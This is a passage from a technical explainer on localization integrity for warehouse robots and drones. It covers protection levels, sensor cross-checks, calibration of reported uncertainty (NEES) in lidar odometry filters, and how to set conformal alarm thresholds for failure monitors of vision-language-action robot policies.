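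Even high confidence in all six movements can't rule out a match to the wrong place. In a stockroom where the shelving has identical uprights every 2.7 m, the uprights constrain forward movement well, so the scan would pass SuperLoc's check, and the residual would also be small. But the software could match each upright to the next one along and place the robot exactly 2.7 m from its true position. The check measures how firmly the scan fixes the robot at one position, not whether the scan would fit equally well elsewhere. Making the shelves distinguishable, for example with a coded marker on each, is the more reliable remedy.

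### Protection levels and alert limits

Aviation has a stricter test of whether satellite navigation is good enough. The receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed without warning only very rarely, for example once in ten million cases. The alert limit is the largest error the current operation can tolerate. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the crew must not rely on satellite navigation for that operation, even if the actual error is tiny.

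For normally distributed errors along one axis, about one in ten million exceeds 5.33 standard deviations. PX4 gives 1.5 m as a typical standard deviation for a satellite receiver's height error, which would mean a protection level of 8 m. If the inspection drone can tolerate a height error of 20 m while crossing open ground and only 4 m while photographing a roof, it could use satellite height for the first sub-task but would need something else, such as a downward range finder, for the second. PX4's default checks accept a standard deviation of up to 5 m, which gives a protection level of about 27 m.

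A full protection level also allows for satellite faults. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. If it has more, it can repeat the calculation, leaving out one satellite each time. If one result differs sharply from the others, the satellite left out of that result is probably faulty. The receiver then adds a margin to the protection level for faults too small for this comparison to detect.

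This check works well against one bad satellite but less well near buildings, where reflections can distort several signals at once. It can fail completely if someone fakes all the satellite signals consistently, because the repeated calculations then agree on the same wrong position and the protection level stays small.

### Comparing independent sources

A second sensor can reveal errors that the first can't. Suppose a robot drives along a smooth corridor and measures 1.00 m of movement from its wheels but 0.20 m from laser matching. If the standard deviations of the two measurements are 2 cm and 3 cm, their difference should have a standard deviation of about 3.6 cm. The actual difference of 80 cm is 22 times as large, so at least one of the measurements is wrong.

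When the wheel and laser estimates disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. The wheels may have spun on a wet floor, or the laser matching may have lost track along the corridor. SuperLoc's confidence for forward movement could help, because a low value would suggest that the laser matching failed. An accelerometer could provide a third estimate.

Zou and colleagues use this kind of comparison for a laser scanner worn on a helmet. Once the particle filter has settled on an area, their software finds a more precise position by scan matching. It checks these matches against the motion measured since the previous scans and their uncertainty, and returns to the particle filter when they look unreliable. Position accuracy was 2.91 m on more than 30 km of street data. That is useful for pedestrian navigation but far too coarse for docking at a shelf.

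Newer versions of PX4 compare the positions from two satellite receivers and, by default, raise a warning if they differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically. In flight, the difference has to last two seconds. PX4 can also expose a stuck or suddenly biased sensor by running several Kalman filters at once, each with a different combination of motion sensor and compass, and switching to the one whose data are most consistent. With PX4's default settings, a single filter is protected against a sensor that stops sending data but not against one that sends badly wrong values.

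Cross-checks work best when the sources fail for different reasons. Interference from a radio tower will affect two receivers on the same drone. Lasers need distinctive shapes, while cameras need light and visible texture. Pritzl and colleagues use this difference by having a robot with a laser scanner detect nearby drones that carry only cameras. The software combines the machines' position estimates and gives less weight to whichever is less reliable at the time.

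Comparing measurements of motion can't reveal a wrong starting point. If the stockroom robot begins in the wrong aisle, its wheel and laser measurements of how far it has driven will still agree. Comparing commanded with measured motion in ROS logs has the same weakness. To catch this error, the robot needs to detect a landmark at a known position, such as a shelf marker or a door with a readable code.

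### The next sub-task sets the tolerance

A position error of 8 cm matters little while a robot drives down an aisle with 30 cm to spare on each side, but it will make the next grasp fail if the arm can correct for only 4 cm. As with the dock's end condition, the limit on position uncertainty has to be based on the error the grasp can tolerate.

The robot can compare its reported uncertainty with that limit before the arm moves. Suppose the robot estimates that it is exactly on the mark, and its errors are normally distributed. If the sideways standard deviation is 1.5 cm, there is a 0.8% chance that the robot is really more than 4 cm to the side. At 3 cm, the chance is 18%, but the chance of a 30 cm error, which would matter in the aisle, is still negligible. A single alarm threshold for the whole task chain would therefore either miss the bad docks or stop the robot needlessly in the aisle.

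Heading error needs its own limit, because a small turn of the base moves the gripper sideways. If the arm reaches 80 cm to a stored position, a heading error of 3° moves the gripper about 4.2 cm. The stockroom's docking check allows 4 cm to the side and 3° of heading, so a dock that barely passes both could leave the gripper about 8 cm from the box. The engineer has to test the two limits together against the error the grasp can correct.

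The grasp also depends on the robot's position relative to the shelf, so a robot that knows its map position exactly will still miss if someone has pushed the shelf 8 cm along the wall. Measuring from the shelf marker avoids this, so the robot can drive with a fairly coarse map position and use the marker for docking and grasping.

PX4's position-loss failsafe uses one error threshold for hovering flight, whether the drone is crossing a field or holding still 3 m from a wall. The operator could set the threshold low enough for the wall, but then the drone might abandon safe flights over the field. Alternatively, a program on the drone's companion computer could read the estimated error from the telemetry and compare it with a separate limit for each sub-task, for example before the drone approaches the wall.

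## Does the reported position uncertainty match the real error?

The reported uncertainty often doesn't match the real error. In recent tests of laser-based position filters, the reported standard deviations were tens to thousands of times too small, even on routes where the position was accurate to about 10 or 20 cm. Other systems report too much uncertainty. Engineers can measure the mismatch against a more accurate reference and correct part of it, but a correction that works on one kind of route may fail on another.

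### The normalised estimation error squared

The usual measure of the mismatch is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). Along one axis, it is the error divided by the reported standard deviation, squared. If a robot is 0.5 m from its estimated position and reports a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the NEES is (0.5/0.05)² = 100. If the reported standard deviations are correct, the NEES averages about 1 over many readings. An average of 100 means that the real errors are about ten times as large as reported, and an average well below 1 means that the reported standard deviations are too large.

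For several coordinates at once, the formula uses the whole covariance:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbf{e}^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{e}$$

$\mathbf{e}$ lists the errors and $\Sigma$ is the reported covariance. The expected average NEES equals the number of coordinates, which is 3 for a position in space and 6 if orientation is included. In the stockroom's docking entry, the camera and the position estimate differed by 2.1 cm to the side and 0.6° in heading, and the reported standard deviations were 1.5 cm and 0.6°. The NEES is therefore 1.96 + 1 = 2.96, compared with an expected value of 2. A correct filter would exceed 2.96 at about 23% of docks.

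A filter can look well calibrated on average if it is overconfident when it reports a small uncertainty and too cautious when it reports a large one. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) calls this the worst failure for safety, because the filter is wrong exactly when its reported uncertainty is low. Grouping the readings by reported uncertainty and checking each group separately can reveal the problem.

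### Why filters become overconfident

Linearisation is one reason the reported uncertainty can be smaller than the real error. A sensor reading, such as the distance to a beacon, depends on position along a curve, and a Kalman filter replaces the curve with a straight line at the estimated position. Because the estimate is slightly wrong, the slope of the line is too, and it changes from one update to the next. These changes can give the filter false information, for example about the compass direction of a robot that measures only the objects around it. Each update then shrinks the covariance a little too much, and after hundreds of updates it no longer covers the error.

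Another cause is treating measurements that share an error as independent. Averaging 1,000 independent laser points, each with 3 cm of noise, gives a standard deviation of 3/√1000 cm, about 0.95 mm. But if the scanner sits 2 cm from where the software assumes, every point shares that error and averaging can't remove it. The filter reports a standard deviation of 0.95 mm when the actual error is 2 cm, which gives a NEES of about 440.

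### Four filters on easy and hard routes

Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, measured overconfidence in four laser-based odometry filters, which track position by adding up measured movement, without an outside fix such as a satellite signal. The easy data were 12 outdoor walks past surroundings with distinct shapes, taken from the Oxford Spires collection. The hard data were 55 routes from GEODE, a collection of symmetric or featureless places such as tunnels.

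The team also ran GLIM, a smoother, on the easy routes. A smoother re-estimates a window of recent scans together, whereas a filter estimates each scan once, as it arrives. The table gives the median across routes. The "too small by" columns give the factor by which the reported standard deviations would have to grow for the median NEES to be right.

| Estimator | Average error, easy routes | Standard deviation too small by | Average error, hard routes | Standard deviation too small by |
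|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LIO2 | 0.09 m | 75 times | 8.0 m | 1,500 times |
| Faster-LIO | 0.12 m | 120 times | 1.9 m | 530 times |
| Point-LIO | 0.23 m | 24 times | 0.8 m | 40 times |
| I2EKF-LO | 2.4 m | 2,600 times | 31 m | 4,800 times |
| GLIM (smoother) | 0.17 m | 5.5 times | not tested | not tested |

On a typical easy route, the four filters' 90% regions never contained the true position. GLIM's contained it at 4.3% of scans, so it was better than the filters but still badly overconfident. An engineer who looked only at position errors would have seen nothing wrong with the first three filters.

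On the hard routes, the reported uncertainty grew far less than the error. Each filter had an average error of at least 5 m on 21 or more of the 55 routes, but the reported uncertainty only grew from millimetres to centimetres. In the worst case, a filter in an urban tunnel reported an uncertainty of centimetres when its error was kilometres. The problem was not limited to routes where the filters got lost, because the 90% regions missed the true position just as often on routes where the average error stayed below 5 m. Distrusting the estimates only in smooth corridors would not solve it either, since a measure of how poorly each scan's surfaces constrained the position explained less than 2% of the variation in NEES.

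These figures treat the reference position as exact. Allowing for interpolation uncertainty between reference positions lowered the NEES by at most 12%, though the data sets include no estimate of survey errors. A bigger limitation is that all four filters share one basic design. The results also don't carry over directly to a robot that regularly corrects its position with shelf markers or satellite readings.

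### What the filters leave out

The size of the reported covariance follows from a short calculation. Each matched laser point adds a fixed amount of information, so the total from one scan is the number of points divided by the assumed noise variance. Fast-LIO2 matched about 5,700 points per scan on one route and assumed a variance of 0.001 m² for each. Spread evenly over three directions, that gives a standard deviation of

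$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.001}{5700}} \approx 0.0007\ \text{m},$$

or 0.7 mm, on a route where the real error was about 6 cm. How badly the scan fits the map never enters the calculation. Rønning and colleagues varied the assumed noise and the spacing of the points, which changed the reported uncertainty greatly. On 22 of 23 combinations of filter and route, the results were consistent with a real error that did not change at all.

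Linearisation can't be the main cause, because the covariances were already far too small after a single update. The team also tested the shared-error explanation by adding an unknown offset common to all the points of a scan. This closed only about a seventh of the gap at a single update. When the offset was applied at every update, it had to be 1.1 m to close the whole gap, although the scans disagreed with the map by about 4 mm.

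The remaining possible cause is the map, which these filters build from their own earlier scans and then treat as exact. If the position drifts by 10 cm, the map drifts with it, and the next scan still fits the map almost perfectly. Rønning and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination and did not build a filter to test it.

*Consistent and Efficient MSCKF-based LiDAR-Inertial Odometry* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a drone study, offers more direct evidence. Its filter keeps no long-term map. It compares surfaces across the last ten scans and removes each surface's unknown position from the calculation instead of assuming an estimate of it is correct. In 20 simulated runs, the filter's NEES averaged 6.7, against an ideal of 6. Four filters that use a map averaged between 142,000 and 1.06 million.

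In six real flights, the new filter's NEES rose to between 264 and 4,131, so its standard deviations were still roughly 7 to 26 times too small. The three map-based filters that the team flew had NEES values between 4.9 million and 10.8 billion on the flights they completed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the new filter's remaining overconfidence to errors that the simulation left out, such as imperfect sensor alignment and clock differences. Treating the map as exact therefore seems to cause most of the overconfidence, and shared sensor errors seem to cause much of the rest.

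The filter with more realistic uncertainty did not always estimate position more accurately. On one 589 m flight, a map-based filter had an error of 0.16% of the route's length and a NEES of 28 million, while the new filter had an error of 0.49% and a NEES of 461. The new filter was more accurate over an open square with few features. Its error there was 1.1%, while two map-based filters lost track completely and the third had an error of 21%. Once a map-based filter had drifted, it kept fitting new scans to a map that was already wrong.

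### Checks without a survey map

Most operators have no precise position reference, but they can detect overconfidence by running two estimators on the same data. The engineer calculates the NEES of the difference between the two estimated positions, using the sum of the estimators' covariances. If the median is too high, at least one estimator is overconfident, unless their errors tend to go in opposite directions. On the easy routes, this test showed that at least one filter in every pair had a standard deviation that was too small by a factor of 13 or more.

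A filter can pass this test even if its reported uncertainty doesn't match its real error, because both estimators may share a mounting error that cancels when the engineer subtracts one position from the other. The result also affects the comparison of wheel and laser measurements described earlier. If the reported uncertainties are far too small, ordinary disagreements look like faults and the robot raises false alarms.

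Valentin describes a test for overconfidence that runs during operation. At each step, the software takes the robot's 90% interval in a random direction and checks whether the true position is inside. It keeps a running score, starting at 1, that compares two explanations, for example that the intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, as claimed, or only 80%. A hit multiplies the score by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, and a miss multiplies it by 0.20/0.10 = 2. For a correct filter, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the alarm threshold can be set at 20 however long the test runs.

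With these numbers, a filter whose 90% intervals contain the true position 80% of the time would reach 20 after about 70 steps on average. If they contained it 70% of the time, reaching 20 would take about 24 steps.

Valentin tried the test on a simulated robot whose filter didn't account for a steady drift in its movement, using 20 runs of 500 steps at each level of drift.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
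|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Double the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

The test therefore failed to flag 11 of the 20 runs with the worst drift. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The 5% limit on false alarms also assumes that past interval misses don't help predict the next one. But position errors usually persist, and in the odometry study the errors of consecutive scans had a correlation of about 0.99. A filter whose intervals are right on average may therefore miss many times in a row and set off a false alarm, although this did not happen in the runs with the least drift.

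The test needs the true position at every step, which is a larger obstacle. In the stockroom, the shelf marker could give a good estimate of it once per dock, if the engineer adds the camera's error to the reported uncertainty. At forty docks an hour, the engineer could detect a filter with 80% coverage in about two hours. Errors at separate docks are also less correlated than errors at consecutive scans.

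### Recalibrating a cautious estimate

The reported uncertainty also determines how much weight a drone gives each new position reading. Suppose the drone's current estimate has a standard deviation of 5 m. If a new reading has a real standard deviation of 10 m but a reported one of 0.2 m, the filter adopts the reading almost entirely, and the typical error doubles to 10 m. With the correct figure, the error would fall to 4.5 m. Overstating the uncertainty usually does less harm. If a reading has a real standard deviation of 0.2 m but a reported one of 1 m, the error after the update is 0.27 m instead of 0.20 m.

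*Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (Yin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds a drone's position by matching its photo to an aerial map with surface heights. The baseline gave every position the same covariance, fitted to past errors. Its 90% regions contained about 97% of the reference positions, so it overstated the uncertainty.

The recalibrated version gives each position its own covariance. It estimates how far small errors in the image and map would move the position, reruns the matching with four altered settings, and measures how far the results lie from the original position. The team set the scale of these figures using a separate set of photos with reference positions. On the main test set, the 90% regions shrank from an average of 14.8 m² to 7.1 m² and contained 92.8% of the reference positions. On a smaller set, coverage moved slightly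 further from 90%, to 98.2%.

Recalibration didn't change the positions, so its benefit had to come from better weighting. The team simulated an update from an estimate with a 5 m standard deviation in each direction and measured the remaining expected squared error. Recalibration reduced it by 7.70% on the 728 photos of the main set and by 5.46% on the 142 photos of the other. Matching failed on 99 of the 728 photos, which recalibration can't improve, so the gain on successful matches was larger. But about 81% of the net gain came from one of the 24 locations.

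A faster method that used only information from the first matching run reduced the error by almost as much. The four extra runs took a median of 6.4 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for the first, so the faster method is more attractive for a flying drone. The test used separate photos of places that were also in the calibration data, so Yin and colleagues leave open whether either method would improve navigation over a whole flight or in a new place.

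### When the reported uncertainty suddenly shrinks

With visual odometry, which tracks movement from camera images, the position estimate can jump just as the reported uncertainty falls. Suppose a drone flies past a blank wall. The camera has few features to follow, so the position estimate drifts and its reported standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.5 m. When the drone passes the end of the wall, the camera may pick up features that the filter can tie to the drone's earlier positions. The filter then corrects the drift, and the standard deviation drops back to 0.1 m. This correction may shift the estimate by half a metre, although the drone barely moved. A program that measures movement as the difference between successive positions would record a large false movement.

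Pritzl and colleagues use a weighting that would catch such a step. They judge each movement by the change between successive covariances, not by their size. If the uncertainty is equal in all directions, the variance they assign to the movement is

$$\mu\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)^2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations before and after. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 m counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 m. The team sets the factor $\mu$ by comparing the odometry with accurate reference positions, because the covariances may be too large or too small. It also sets a minimum and a maximum for the result, so that a covariance that never changes can't make a movement look perfect.

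### Uses that tolerate a wrong covariance

An overconfident position estimate makes the stated probability of being within tolerance too high. With a standard deviation of 1.5 cm, the stockroom robot's chance of being more than 4 cm to the side was 0.8%. If that standard deviation were too small by GLIM's factor of 5.5, the real chance would be 62%. Protection levels and PX4's position-loss failsafe also depend on an estimated error in metres, so an overconfident filter would make protection levels too small and trigger the failsafe too late.

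PX4's test of incoming readings can also reject correct ones. Suppose a drone's position estimate has drifted by 3 m, but the filter reports a standard deviation of 2 cm. With the gate of 5 and the satellite noise of 0.5 m used earlier, the largest innovation allowed is 2.5 m, so the filter would reject a correct satellite reading and keep its wrong position.

Even when the reported uncertainty is the wrong size, its ranking of positions and its relative changes can still be useful, because multiplying every standard deviation by the same factor alters neither. In an early experiment at three locations, Yin and colleagues found that the ranking improved as the calibration got worse. Within each location, positions with a higher reported uncertainty tended to have larger errors, but the typical reported uncertainty was about 4 m everywhere, while the typical error was 0.18 m at one location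 and 9.88 m at another. In a later set of photos from 24 locations, the median correlation between the same kind of signal and the error was practically zero, so an engineer has to test the ranking on the machine's own data.

The factor was not constant for the four odometry filters. Multiplying Fast-LIO2's standard deviation by 75, which suited the easy routes, would still have left it about 20 times too small on the hard ones. The growth in standard deviation from millimetres to centimetres may not be a usable warning, because the two collections used different scanners and settings, and either could have caused it.

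The engineer can avoid the problem at the dock by replacing the theoretical probability with a measured frequency. The engineer groups past dockings by reported uncertainty and counts how often the offset measured from the shelf marker exceeded 4 cm. If it did in 6% of dockings with a reported standard deviation between 1 and 2 cm, 6% is the probability to use before the next grasp after a docking in that range. Estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes about 240 dockings, or six hours of work.

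## How are alarm thresholds set, and how many failures do they catch in time?

Engineers usually set an alarm threshold at a level that only a small share of successful runs, such as 5%, would cross. That share is the target false-alarm rate, and on familiar tasks the actual rate is close to it on average. In one simulated test, a monitor caught 53% of failures in time with a 10% target and 73% with a 20% target. On new tasks, the same thresholds produced up to nearly twice as many false alarms. False alarms also add up along a task chain, so a threshold that looks strict for one sub-task can interrupt a quarter of the chains that would have succeeded.

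### A threshold from 99 good grasps

The standard method is conformal prediction, which needs only recorded successes. Suppose the stockroom robot has a failure score for grasping, where a higher score means more trouble, and an engineer has recorded 99 successful grasps. The engineer finds the highest score each grasp reached, sorts the 99 values and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest, say 0.62. Any later grasp whose score rises above 0.62 sets off an alarm.

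The false-alarm rate follows from counting. If the next good grasp resembles the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It lies above the threshold only if it takes one of the places from 96 to 100, which has a 5% chance. This works for any score, whatever its scale. For $n$ successful runs and a target rate $\alpha$, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give the rule as taking the $k$-th smallest value, where

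$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no threshold is strict enough. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 successes and a 1% target at least 99. In their real-robot tests, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes to calibrate with, so they could not set any target below about 7%.

Engineers have to set the threshold from the highest score in each run, because a robot checks the score many times per run. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, instead set theirs at the 95th percentile of the scores from single steps. If 5% of steps lie above the threshold, a run of 300 steps has about 15 of them. Their monitor ranked the steps just before a failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.972, but it gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. Some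 of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs, but an operator could hardly work with three warnings per attempt.

### What the 5% leaves out

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over the thresholds that different sets of 99 grasps would have produced. A single threshold's actual rate usually lies between about 2% and 10%. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated their calibration 14 times with a 10% target. The false-alarm rate averaged 9.3% on familiar tasks, but only 8 of the 14 thresholds met the target.

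The false-alarm rate is also an average over items. If nine in ten grasps are of boxes, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the tenth is of a soft bag, with a rate of 23%, the overall rate is 5%. People handling the bags would see an alarm on nearly one in four successful grasps. A separate threshold for bags would fix this, provided the engineer has at least 19 successful bag grasps.

Conformal prediction also doesn't show how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that raised an alarm at random on one grasp in twenty would meet the 5% target and catch one failure in twenty. To find out how many failures a threshold catches, the engineer has to test it on recorded failures.

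### A threshold that changes during the task

A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid a false alarm at the most difficult moment of a good run. For example, the score may jump when the gripper touches a box, even if the grasp goes well. The same score during the reach would be a bad sign, but it wouldn't trigger an alarm.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), uses a threshold that varies over the run. At time $t$ it equals the average score of successful runs at that time plus a margin. In a common version, the margin is proportional to how much the successful scores vary at that time:

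$$\eta_t = \mu_t + q\, s_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average and $s_t$ the spread. The engineer computes both from one group of successful runs and uses a second group to find the factor $q$. For each run in the second group, the engineer records the largest number of spreads by which the run exceeded the average, then applies the conformal rule to these numbers. A successful run then stays below the threshold at every moment with at least 95% probability, averaged in the same way as before.

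Suppose $q$ is 2.5. Two seconds into the stockroom robot's reach, the average score is 0.20 and the spread is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.30. When the gripper closes at 4 seconds, the average is 0.50 and the spread is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.75. A score of 0.45 at 2 seconds would set off an alarm while the gripper is still open. A constant threshold would miss it, because the threshold would have to be around 0.75 to avoid false alarms when the gripper closes.

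FAIL-Detect's best score also needs no examples of failure. A network learns to turn the observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from zero, and its squared distance from zero is the score. Xu and colleagues tested this and several other scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% for the best score in simulation and 74% for the best score on the robot. Choosing the best score after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

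A time-dependent threshold assumes that runs keep roughly the same pace, so in a task chain the clock should restart at each handoff, like STAC's running total.

### False alarms along a chain

About 20 of every 100 chains fail in the stockroom. Suppose the monitor for each of the six sub-tasks catches 80% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If false alarms are independent, a successful chain has a 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, chance of finishing without one. In 100 chains, the monitors would therefore catch 16 of the 20 failures and raise at least one false alarm in about 21 of the 80 successful chains.

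Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With a failure rate $\pi$ of 0.20, a detection rate $d$ of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 0.265, 43% of alarms are correct. The true figure would be a little lower, because healthy sub-tasks in the 20 of every 100 chains that fail can also set off false alarms.

Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold for each sub-task. Keeping the whole chain's false-alarm rate at 5% requires a rate of at most 0.85% for each sub-task. The engineer then needs at least 117 successful attempts at each sub-task instead of 19, and the monitors miss more failures. The table shows how many more, assuming the scores of good and failed sub-tasks follow two bell curves of equal width.

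| False-alarm rate per sub-task | Good chains with a false alarm | False alarms in 80 good chains | Failures caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.5% | 21 | 16 |
| 2% | 11.4% | 9 | 13 |
| 0.85% | 5.0% | 4 | 11 |

The strictest setting removes 17 false alarms but also 5 real ones. That may be worthwhile if each alarm stops the robot and calls a worker, but it may not be if an alarm only makes the robot dock again.

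The engineer can also divide the 5% unequally. The grasp causes nearly half of the stockroom's failures, so it could get 3% and the other five sub-tasks 0.4% each. With the same bell curves, this raises the share of failures caught only from 54% to about 58%.

False alarms are often not independent. An oddly shaped item may raise the scores for finding, grasping and placing it, so that several alarms fall in the same chain and fewer than 26.5% of successful chains raise a false alarm. In that case the engineer can calibrate on whole chains. For each of 99 successful chains, the engineer puts the six sub-tasks' scores on a common scale and notes the highest, then uses the 95th smallest of these 99 values as the threshold. The 5% false alarm rate then applies to the whole chain, whether or not the alarms cluster.

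### Conditions that differ from the calibration runs

The counting argument fails if new runs don't resemble the calibration runs. In simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 20% of successful runs raised them on 19.2% for familiar tasks and 37.2% for new ones.

Xu and colleagues saw a larger effect on their real robot. They crumpled the towel before the start, put an unfamiliar spatula next to it, or replaced the cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of their monitors flagged most runs, in some cases including nearly every successful one. The successful runs were often slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs from the changed setting worked better, but an operator would have to collect such runs for every change.

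*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares for the changes in advance. The team added objects or clutter to scenes, reworded the instructions, and ran the policy again. They used the new runs both to train SAFE's classifier and to set its threshold. The table compares the two methods by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. A perfect monitor scores 1.

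| Policy and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases, but with π0 on the real arm, a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have had a higher F1 score than either. Such a monitor scores well when failures are common, as they were here (about 58% of runs), because F1 gives no credit for staying silent on a good run. The F1 figures also don't depend on when the alarm came, and they are averages over nine false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%, although few operators would accept a false alarm on most good runs. An operator would learn more from the detection and false-alarm rates at a single threshold.

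Rajaprakash and colleagues set the real-arm thresholds for π0 using 23 successful runs, 14 under normal conditions and 9 under altered ones. Collecting altered runs on a robot is slow, so they also trained the classifier entirely in simulation and used real altered runs only to set the threshold. This worked better than training on the small real data set.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. A threshold set on mixed runs keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% only if the robot meets the same mix of conditions at work. If half of the calibration grasps took place in a cluttered aisle and half in tidy ones, the rate might be 9% in the cluttered aisle and 1% in the tidy ones, and a robot that spent a whole week in the cluttered aisle would have the 9% rate all week.

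### Alarms that come too late

In the missed grasp described earlier, the gripper closes beside the box at 4 seconds and the robot drives off empty at 8 seconds. Suppose the software gives up on a run after 20 seconds. A monitor that raised an alarm at 19 seconds on every failed run and never on a good one would have a detection rate of 100%, no false alarms and an AUROC of 1.0. But its alarm would come 11 seconds after the robot drove off, too late to save the grasp.

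Late alarms tend to score well because failures are easier to detect after they happen. An empty gripper on the way to the packing table is much easier to recognise than a reach that is about to go wrong. If a metric counts an alarm at any point in the run as a detection, a monitor can score better by raising alarms later.

Some thresholds cause late alarms because of how they are set. STAC adds up the disagreement between successive plans, so its total can only grow, and a successful run has its highest total at the end. A constant threshold based on these final totals is close to the total of a long successful run, and a failing run must accumulate that much disagreement before it sets off the alarm. Xu and colleagues found that in nearly all of their simulated tests, STAC's alarms came after the average successful run would have finished.

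Measuring alarm times as a share of the time limit can also make late alarms look early. In Römer and colleagues' tests, STAC's first alarm came 42% of the way through the time allowed. With a 20-second limit, that is 8.4 seconds, and a good grasp may take only 5.

A useful alarm leaves enough time to react. If a robot computes a new score every 0.4 seconds and its arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, trouble has to show in the score about 0.7 seconds before the gripper closes. A drone flying at 5 m/s needs more time. Braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 2 seconds and 5 m, and a half-second reaction delay adds 2.5 m. The drone therefore needs 7.5 m to stop, so an alarm raised 6 m from a wall is too late to prevent a collision, even if it predicts the collision correctly.

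### Requiring detection before the failure

Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to mark the earliest moment in the video of each failed run when the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. Their monitor is a small network that takes the internal activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model as input, and they trained it only on the part of each failed run before that moment.

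The training choice made a large difference. The main measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of failures caught in time against the false-alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%, scaled so that 100 is perfect. Alarms raised at random at the start of runs would score 20. On kinds of movement absent from the training data, the monitor scored 39.0. Labelling every step of a failed run as a failure, as SAFE does, lowered the score to 21.6, barely better than random alarms. Training on the steps after a failure seems to teach a monitor to recognise failures that have already happened.

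The real-robot results were much weaker. On a task left out of training, the monitor scored 25.8 and a version of SAFE scored 25.1. Moving the marked failure times one second later put SAFE ahead, so the monitor's lead depends on exactly when a mistake is marked as apparent.

The team set the threshold with a method that tests many candidates against two requirements, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. It keeps only those for which the calibration runs give strong statistical evidence that both requirements are met. With 90% confidence, any threshold it keeps meets both, as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs. If no candidate passes, the method gives no threshold. For example, with 70 successful calibration runs and a 20% limit on false alarms, a threshold passes only if it set off alarms in at most 4 of those runs.

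The table compares this joint method with ordinary conformal thresholds for the same monitor. The joint method had to show that the monitor caught at least 35% of failures in time.

| Threshold | Repetitions that gave a threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 10% target | 14 of 14 | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
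| Conformal, 20% target | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Joint, 20% limit | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

On new tasks, the joint method kept the average false alarm rate under 20%, while the ordinary threshold with the same target did not. The ordinary threshold with a 10% target gave almost the same results as the joint method. Most of the benefit on new tasks seems to come from a stricter threshold, which an engineer can choose without the extra statistics. The comparison is rough because the joint method's figures cover only the seven repetitions in which the method produced a threshold.

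The joint method's more distinctive advantage is that it gives no threshold when it cannot guarantee the required limits. It never gave one for a 10% limit, so an engineer would know before deployment that the monitor or the calibration data were not good enough. The method also allows a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real, because it bounds both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which Bayes' rule needs. In these tests the bound was 71%, but more than half of the calibration runs were failures. For a stockroom grasp that fails one time in ten, the same two limits guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are real.

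These rates are also worse than the 5% false alarm rate and 80% detection rate in the chain example. If each of the six sub-tasks had the rates in the first row of the table, 9.3% and 53.4%, 100 stockroom chains would produce about 35 false alarms and 11 timely real ones.

### Predicting the result of the next movements

The monitors described so far assess what the robot has already seen and planned. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the planned movements will lead to. One network learns to score camera images by how much they resemble the later parts of failed runs. A second network uses the current image and planned movements to predict how the first network would represent the scene after those movements, and the first network's scoring layer then scores that prediction. The two scores have separate conformal thresholds, and crossing either one sets off the alarm.

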